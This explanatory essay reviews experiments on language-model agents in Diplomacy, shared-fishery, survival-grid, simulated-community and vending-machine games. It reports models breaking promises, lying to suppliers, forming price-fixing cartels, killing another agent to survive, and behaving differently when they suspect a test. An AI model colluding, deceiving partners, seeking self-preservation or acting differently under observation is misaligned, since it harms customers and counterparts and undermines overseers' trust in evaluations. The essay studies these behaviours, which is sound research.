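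Duffy and colleagues had general-purpose models play France in Diplomacy, without special training, against six copies of a small model. OpenAI's o3 did best, scoring 41.2 on a scale that combines survival, supply centres and early victory. Kimi-K2 scored 40.6, and the weakest model scored 29.4.

o3 also stayed on better terms with the other players than Kimi-K2 did, but this may have held it back. When Duffy and colleagues removed negotiation, o3's lead grew to 3.1 points. They suggest that o3 had been reluctant to take territory from its allies. *SPIN-Bench* (2025) offers a different explanation for a similar pattern in OpenAI's o1, which also held fewer supply centres when it could negotiate: that social interaction disrupts a model's planning. Neither experiment separates restraint from confusion.

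Four of the models broke an average of 35% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) to 51% (Kimi-K2) of their promises. They broke 60% to 78% of promises to support another player's units or join an attack, but only 10% to 30% of promises to stay neutral. Duffy and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the models understood which promises would limit them most. Incompetence could also explain part of the difference, because the count includes failures to act and the models often got support orders wrong, while staying neutral mostly requires doing nothing.

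As a model gained supply centres, the other players usually became less friendly towards it, and nearly every model came to see more of the others as enemies. Coalition theory broadly predicts this when weaker players have reason to combine against the strongest.

In a separate experiment, Duffy and colleagues had the six other powers treat Turkey as an enemy and gave Turkey one round of negotiation to change their minds. Lies and sincere apologies worked better than appeals to reason, empathy or fairness. A fake administrator's command changed the other players' attitudes the most. All six were played by copies of one small model, which may have been unusually gullible, but the result shows that one model can win over another without offering it anything.

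Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained a large language model, Qwen3-235B, on the negotiated game itself. Its reward was one point for each supply centre gained and minus one for each lost. One training run improved the model's play, but another stalled because the model never learned to use the command that ends a phase of the game.

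Yan and colleagues tested whether the model's negotiating changed during the successful run by asking other language models to tell its early messages from its late ones. They did this better when told to look for talk of "your area" and "my area", but not significantly better when told to look for pacts with powers the model secretly planned to attack. So training changed how the model discussed territory, but there is no good evidence that it made the model more treacherous or more loyal. The model also earned a small reward for every message and learned to send duplicates, so the number of messages is poor evidence of how useful its allies were to it.

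### What made the alliances possible

Selfish learners formed partnerships in Wolfpack, where a joint capture rewarded both wolves immediately and neither could keep the other's share. In Gifting and Prisoner's Buddy, an agent could lose by being the only one to cooperate, and selfish learners failed to form alliances unless something made their partners more reliable. Enforced contracts were the most direct way to do this, and they worked even though the agents cared only about their own rewards. Baker's method required no enforcement, but the trainer had to give agents a temporary stake in one another's rewards.

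Communication helped agents find good joint plans but gave them no reason to follow those plans. In Kramár and colleagues' experiments, agents had a reason to keep agreements when others remembered who had cheated and were willing to punish them. The threat of punishment protected agreements only while the punishers were strong enough to hurt the cheat, so the most successful cheat waited until late in the game to break an agreement.

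## What do language-model agents do when they can share, trade or fight?

The agents in Gathering and Fruit Market began with no knowledge of food or trade and learned only from their rewards in the game. A language model has been trained on text about fishing villages, cartels and sieges before the game starts. Researchers who study language models in simulated societies usually describe the situation in words and ask the model for an action, without training it on the results.

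So if a model shares food in one of these simulations, it hasn't learned from the simulation that sharing is beneficial. We can compare its behaviour with an optimal policy only if the researchers gave it a clear goal and we can work out what would have served that goal best. Incompetence can also look like greed, which may be what happened when language models broke their promises in Diplomacy.

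### Five agents and a lake

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti et al., 2024) introduced GovSim, a test of whether language models can manage a shared resource. In one version, five copies of a model fish from the same lake. Each month they decide how many tons to catch and then hold a discussion. The remaining fish breed, but if the agents catch too many, the fish die out. In other versions, the agents graze sheep on a common pasture or run factories that pollute. A run lasts up to 12 months.

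Taking slightly too much can empty the lake. Suppose it holds 100 tons of fish, and whatever the five agents leave doubles by the next month, up to a limit of 100. If each agent takes 10 tons a month, the lake refills every time, and each catches 120 tons in a year. If each takes 12 tons, 40 tons remain and grow to only 80. After a second month at that rate, 20 tons remain and grow to 40. In the third month the agents can take only 8 tons each, which empties the lake and brings each agent's total catch to 32 tons.

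*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) reports that only a small fraction of models kept the resource going in GovSim, and attributes most failures to poor reasoning about long-term consequences. It also reports that Willis and colleagues (2025) got better results in similar games by making agents consider the future explicitly. A collapse in GovSim is therefore weak evidence of greed. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) describes another remedy, a line in the prompt that gives the largest catch everyone could take without shrinking the stock. Agents can still take more than that, so if the line is enough to prevent a collapse, they were willing to hold back but hadn't worked out the limit.

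In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents can also propose and vote on rules for the fishery, and the simulation enforces the rules they adopt. When fish were plentiful, this raised the rate at which the whole community survived by 22.5 percentage points. The advantage disappeared when the lake couldn't feed all five, partly because better fishing rules can't keep five agents alive on food for four. Enforceable contracts helped the agents in Gifting for a similar reason, but those contracts served two agents at the expense of a third, while the fishery rules could benefit everyone.

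All agents in GovSim have the same right to fish, and none can attack or otherwise get rid of its competitors, so the game tests their restraint.

### Two agents and no food

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, put language-model agents in a harsher world based on Sugarscape, a 1996 simulation in which simple agents wander a grid gathering sugar. Standing still uses 1 unit of energy per step and moving uses 2, and an agent that runs out dies. An energy source provides 50 units. Agents can send messages, give energy away, use 150 units to produce offspring, or kill another agent and take its energy. The prompt lists these rules but sets no goal.

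When energy was plentiful, GPT-4o agents shared often and attacked occasionally, while GPT-4.1 mini agents shared little and reproduced a lot. In a world with two rich patches of energy, the GPT-4.1 mini agents mostly stopped moving once they had plenty and the population had reached its limit, but GPT-4o agents kept exploring. In one published example, an agent had 343 units of energy, enough to stand still for 343 steps, and ten energy sources nearby. Its notes mentioned accumulating energy systematically, but it stayed where it was. Theories of resource acquisition would predict more gathering, but they assume a goal that more energy would serve, and nobody had given these agents one.

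Masumori and Ikegami then placed two agents side by side with 20 units of energy each and no energy sources. Each lives for about 20 steps if both stand still, but an agent that immediately kills the other lives for about 40. Their combined lifespan is about 40 steps either way, so the game is close to constant-sum if survival is their only goal.

In some trials, the researchers added one sentence to the prompt, describing the agent as a player in a simulation game. In a separate test, they ordered a single agent to fetch some treasure, and warned it that it would have to cross poison and would soon die. The results were as follows:

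| Model | Attacked | Shared | Attacked when told it was a game | Obeyed the order to cross poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 0% | 17% | 33% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 17% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 83% | 0% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% | 83% |

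Five of the eight models never attacked the other agent, even though killing it was the only way to live longer. In many trials the two agents searched for food together until both died. GPT-4o attacked most often and sometimes apologized for it.

Masumori and Ikegami conclude that the models absorbed a survival instinct from human writing. But if a single drive explained both tests, the models that killed to stay alive should also have avoided the poison. GPT-4o fits this pattern. Gemini 2.5 Pro doesn't, because it attacked in half of its trials but always walked into the poison. Claude 3.5 Haiku usually gave energy away when starving, but usually refused to cross the poison. Refusing may also be common sense, since an agent that dies on the way can't collect the treasure.

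The effect of the "game" sentence is harder to interpret. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that GPT-4o attacked less because its earlier attacks reflected a genuine instinct rather than strategic play. But the sentence may have led the model to continue a story about a friendly game instead of one about survival. There also seem to have been very few trials, since every rate is a multiple of one sixth. If there were six trials of each kind, GPT-4o's attacks fell from five to one, and a difference at least that large would occur by chance about 8% of the time if the sentence had no effect.

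### Changing what a community values

In *Human Values Matter*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether instructions about values could change a whole society, using a simulated community of 25 residents, all controlled by GPT-4o. Each day a resident can work at one of three factories, explore, add to the population or do nothing. Residents can also send messages, give resources away, attack one another or merge factories. Each resident starts with seven to nine units of resources and uses about one per day, so a resident with no income lasts about a week.

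A factory with n workers produces

maximum output ÷ (1 + e^(−0.3(n − 6)))

and divides it equally among them. If a factory's maximum is 10, six workers produce 5 units and get 0.83 each, while ten produce about 7.7 and get 0.77 each. Each new worker therefore raises the total but reduces everyone else's share. The three factories' maximums add up to 25, which the community would need in full to feed everyone, and the formula never quite reaches the maximum. At the start, then, there isn't enough to go round.

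Zhang and colleagues wrote prompts that emphasised or removed one of the ten basic human values listed by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. They applied these prompts to all or only some of the residents and measured the average population over time. The factories stayed the same, so differences between the communities came from the prompts or from chance.

Removing benevolence or security made the population collapse quickly, and emphasising either made it more stable. Emphasising power or stimulation kept the population low. Instructions about conformity made almost no difference. More surprisingly, removing tradition produced a brief boom and then a fairly robust community.

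Average population changed abruptly rather than steadily as more residents received the instructions. The abrupt change came when about 25% of residents lacked benevolence, or when about 75% put power first, so even a minority of uncaring residents could do great damage to this community.

To measure how close a community was to collapse, Zhang and colleagues estimated two population levels. A community tends to return to the higher level after a small loss, but tends to keep shrinking if it falls below the lower one. With no instructions about values, the two levels were 19 residents apart. The gap was 21.4 without tradition, 11.2 without power and only 5.4 without benevolence, so in that last case the deaths of six residents could be enough to start a collapse. Removing power made the community more fragile even though emphasising it also did harm, which suggests ambition is not simply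 bad for a group.

They also asked GPT-5 to search the residents' messages and actions for seven kinds of behaviour: cooperation, betrayal, deception, misinformation, power-seeking, self-preservation and sycophancy. They divided each behaviour's count by the average number of actions per agent, and calculated how these rates varied with the instructions.

Emphasising power correlated with more betrayal and more deception (0.87 each), and also with more cooperation (0.67). These findings are compatible if the residents are cooperating against somebody. In one message, a resident invited another to join forces "for a guaranteed attack", which is the same kind of alliance as two of Jackson and Nei's countries joining to conquer a third. The number of cooperative acts can therefore rise while a community becomes more dangerous.

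In other exchanges, a resident told to value benevolence gave resources to a neighbour who asked for help, and one without benevolence reassured a weaker resident before attacking it. Benevolence was also associated with more sycophancy (0.79).

These results are good evidence that prompts can push the same model towards mutual help or predation. They are much weaker evidence about what GPT-4o values without instructions. An agent that seeks power after being told to value it hasn't discovered that power helps it achieve other goals. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that prompts produce only temporary tendencies, that GPT-5 may share the residents' biases, and that they deliberately made resources scarce enough for cooperation to matter. Losing benevolence might be less deadly in a richer community.

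### Rival vending machines

*Vending-Bench 2*, a test from the AI-testing company Andon Labs, gives agents a clearer goal. A model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine for a year. It has to find suppliers, negotiate by email, set prices and deal with unhappy customers. The model is told in the prompt that it will be "judged solely" on its bank balance at the end. In the Arena version, several models run machines at the same location. They can email and trade with one another, but each gets its own score.

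Futurism reported that in an early run, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel to fix prices, an alliance at the customers' expense. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.6 and two later Claude models, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, lied about paying refunds and used their control over supplies to dictate a competitor's prices. The last tactic is the closest to monopolisation, because a rival that depends on another agent for its stock can't easily refuse that agent's terms.

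Opus 4.8 did less of this but still fixed prices, and sometimes agreed with rivals to divide up the market. In one game, it reached an agreement and then raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34%. It also warned a rival that had cut its prices that it and another seller had much larger reserves and would outlast the rival in a price war. The cartel could thus use its savings to punish outsiders, which is consistent with the theory of resource acquisition. Yet Opus 4.8 exploited the cartel poorly. It made less money than Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, charged too much, often left its machine mostly empty and sent large sums to fraudulent suppliers.

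### A cartel that lasted a day

In July 2026, Andon Labs ran games between Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese model Kimi K3. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that the models began coordinating prices after learning that they would compete on a busy street. According to a Ukrainian news report, Сизов's *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (2026), the sellers were paying $1.50 a bottle for drinks, and Sol proposed that none of them charge less than $2.15. When the others agreed, Sol immediately dropped its own price to $2.14.

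Opus's water sales fell to zero overnight. Opus accused Sol of manipulation but declined to report it, reasoning that Sol had competed rather than committed fraud. When Opus then matched the price of $2.14, Sol complained to the simulated management and demanded a penalty. Management sent a stock reply and never intervened.

An example with invented sales figures shows why such agreements are fragile. Suppose 90 customers a day buy from whichever machine is cheapest, and divide equally if prices are the same. At $2.15, each of the three sellers makes $19.50 a day. A seller that charges $2.14 while the others stay at $2.15 makes $57.60, a gain of $38.10. If the others respond the next day by selling at cost, the cheat loses that gain within two days. If they merely match its price, each seller makes $19.20 a day from then on, 30 cents less than under the agreement. In that case, cheating is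 profitable if fewer than 127 days remain after the first day of cheating.

Sol's behaviour was therefore not necessarily the best policy, even for an agent that cared only about money, because the best policy depended on how the others would respond and how much of the year was left. Even perfectly rational sellers would struggle to sustain a cartel with a fixed end date, for the same reason that players struggle to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma with a known last round.

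The Cooperative AI Foundation's 2025 report *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* divides failures among AI systems into miscoordination, where agents with compatible goals fail to work together; conflict, where their goals differ; and collusion, where they cooperate in a way that harms others. The July sellers went from collusion to conflict in about a day. That change left customers better off, though only by a cent, so making agents better at keeping promises to one another wouldn't always make them safer for everyone else.

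### A newer group without a cartel

The next set of games turned out differently. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), published in September, reports six solo runs for each model and four games in which the three competed. The average final balances were as follows:

| Model | Alone | Competing with the other two |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 |
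| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 |

Each model made 12% to 27% less when it had competitors, so all three could have gained from a working cartel, but none of them formed one. Opus 5 had proposed or joined a cartel in all six of its arena games, whereas Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and always rejected it.

The models refused to collude but were still dishonest. Opus 5.5 once multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged these lower prices. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that suppliers had never charged it for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw. Grok 4.7 lied to both suppliers and rivals, and its notes included a policy of hiding duplicate shipments. Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text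 available to the model or the model's reasoning showed that it had invented the number on purpose.

Deception wasn't necessary for high profits in this environment either. GPT-6 Astra never lied, and the $15,515 it made in the solo test was the most of any model at that point. This doesn't show whether Astra would have made more by lying, because the comparison is between different models.

### Prompts and roles

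In the vending games, the prompt casts the model as a manager judged only by its bank balance. The model might treat the task as a game with its own rules, just as a person can bluff at poker without being dishonest at work. The role probably explains why the models tried so hard to make money. It doesn't explain why Opus 5 formed cartels in every game and Opus 5.5 in none, since both had the same aim. They faced different opponents, but Opus 5.5 repeatedly rejected cartels in its own reasoning, so a lack of willing partners can't be the whole explanation.

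The behaviour of the two starving agents also depended on the model. Under the same prompt, GPT-4o usually attacked and Claude 3.5 Haiku usually shared. A prompt can change a model's behaviour a great deal, as it did in Zhang and colleagues' community, but models differ in their default behaviour.

### Knowing that it is a test

A model may also behave differently because it suspects that researchers are watching. Opus 4.8 often recognised that it was in a simulation, and this affected it in opposite ways. In one game it reasoned that the simulation allowed price coordination and went ahead, but in another it refused because it judged collusion risky and probably against the rules. Andon Labs found that when Opus 4.8 declined to do something unethical, it seemed to be afraid of the consequences. An earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had more often given ethical reasons for refusing to collude.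 A model that refuses out of fear might collude if it expected nobody to find out.

Suspicion can also make a model a poor trading partner. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese report on Andon Labs' results, describes how Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the solo vending test and recalled details from a paper about it. The model suspected a trap when a supplier went bankrupt, and doubted that the businesses it dealt with were real. It placed orders too small for wholesale prices, bargained weakly and came twelfth. Its suspicions were partly correct, because the test does include dishonest suppliers and unexpected bankruptcies, but an agent that trusts nobody also gives up the gains from dealing with honest partners.

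In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) measured how much this kind of awareness matters, though not in games with several agents. peralice gave models a task that tempted them to take an improper shortcut. Fable 5.2 took it in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt included a line identifying the task as part of a benchmark. The same line reduced the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and peralice calls the results very tentative, but the difference for Fable 5.2 is large.

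cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses a related figure from Anthropic's own safety audits. Investigators used tools that read a model's internal activity to judge whether it was treating the situation as a test and letting that influence a substantive choice. They found this in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. As cheema points out, Anthropic hasn't reported how much the awareness changed Mythos 5.2's behaviour, or in which direction.

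These figures make Opus 5.5's refusals to collude hard to interpret. It may have refused in some cases because it suspected a test. But its audit figure is only four percentage points higher than Opus 5's, while Opus 5 joined cartels in every game and Opus 5.5 joined none. Greater awareness of being tested probably doesn't account for the whole change, unless the vending test is much easier to recognise than the audits or Opus 5.5 reacts much more strongly than Opus 5 when it recognises a test.

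In December 2026, Andon Labs published the first results of *Make Me a Million-Bench*, in which Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five real companies with $1,000 apiece. The companies offered such different things, from translations to funeral programmes, that they had little reason to form cartels or fight over customers. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, reports that all 15 lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra made no sales but ranked first because it lost the least, an average of $89 per company.
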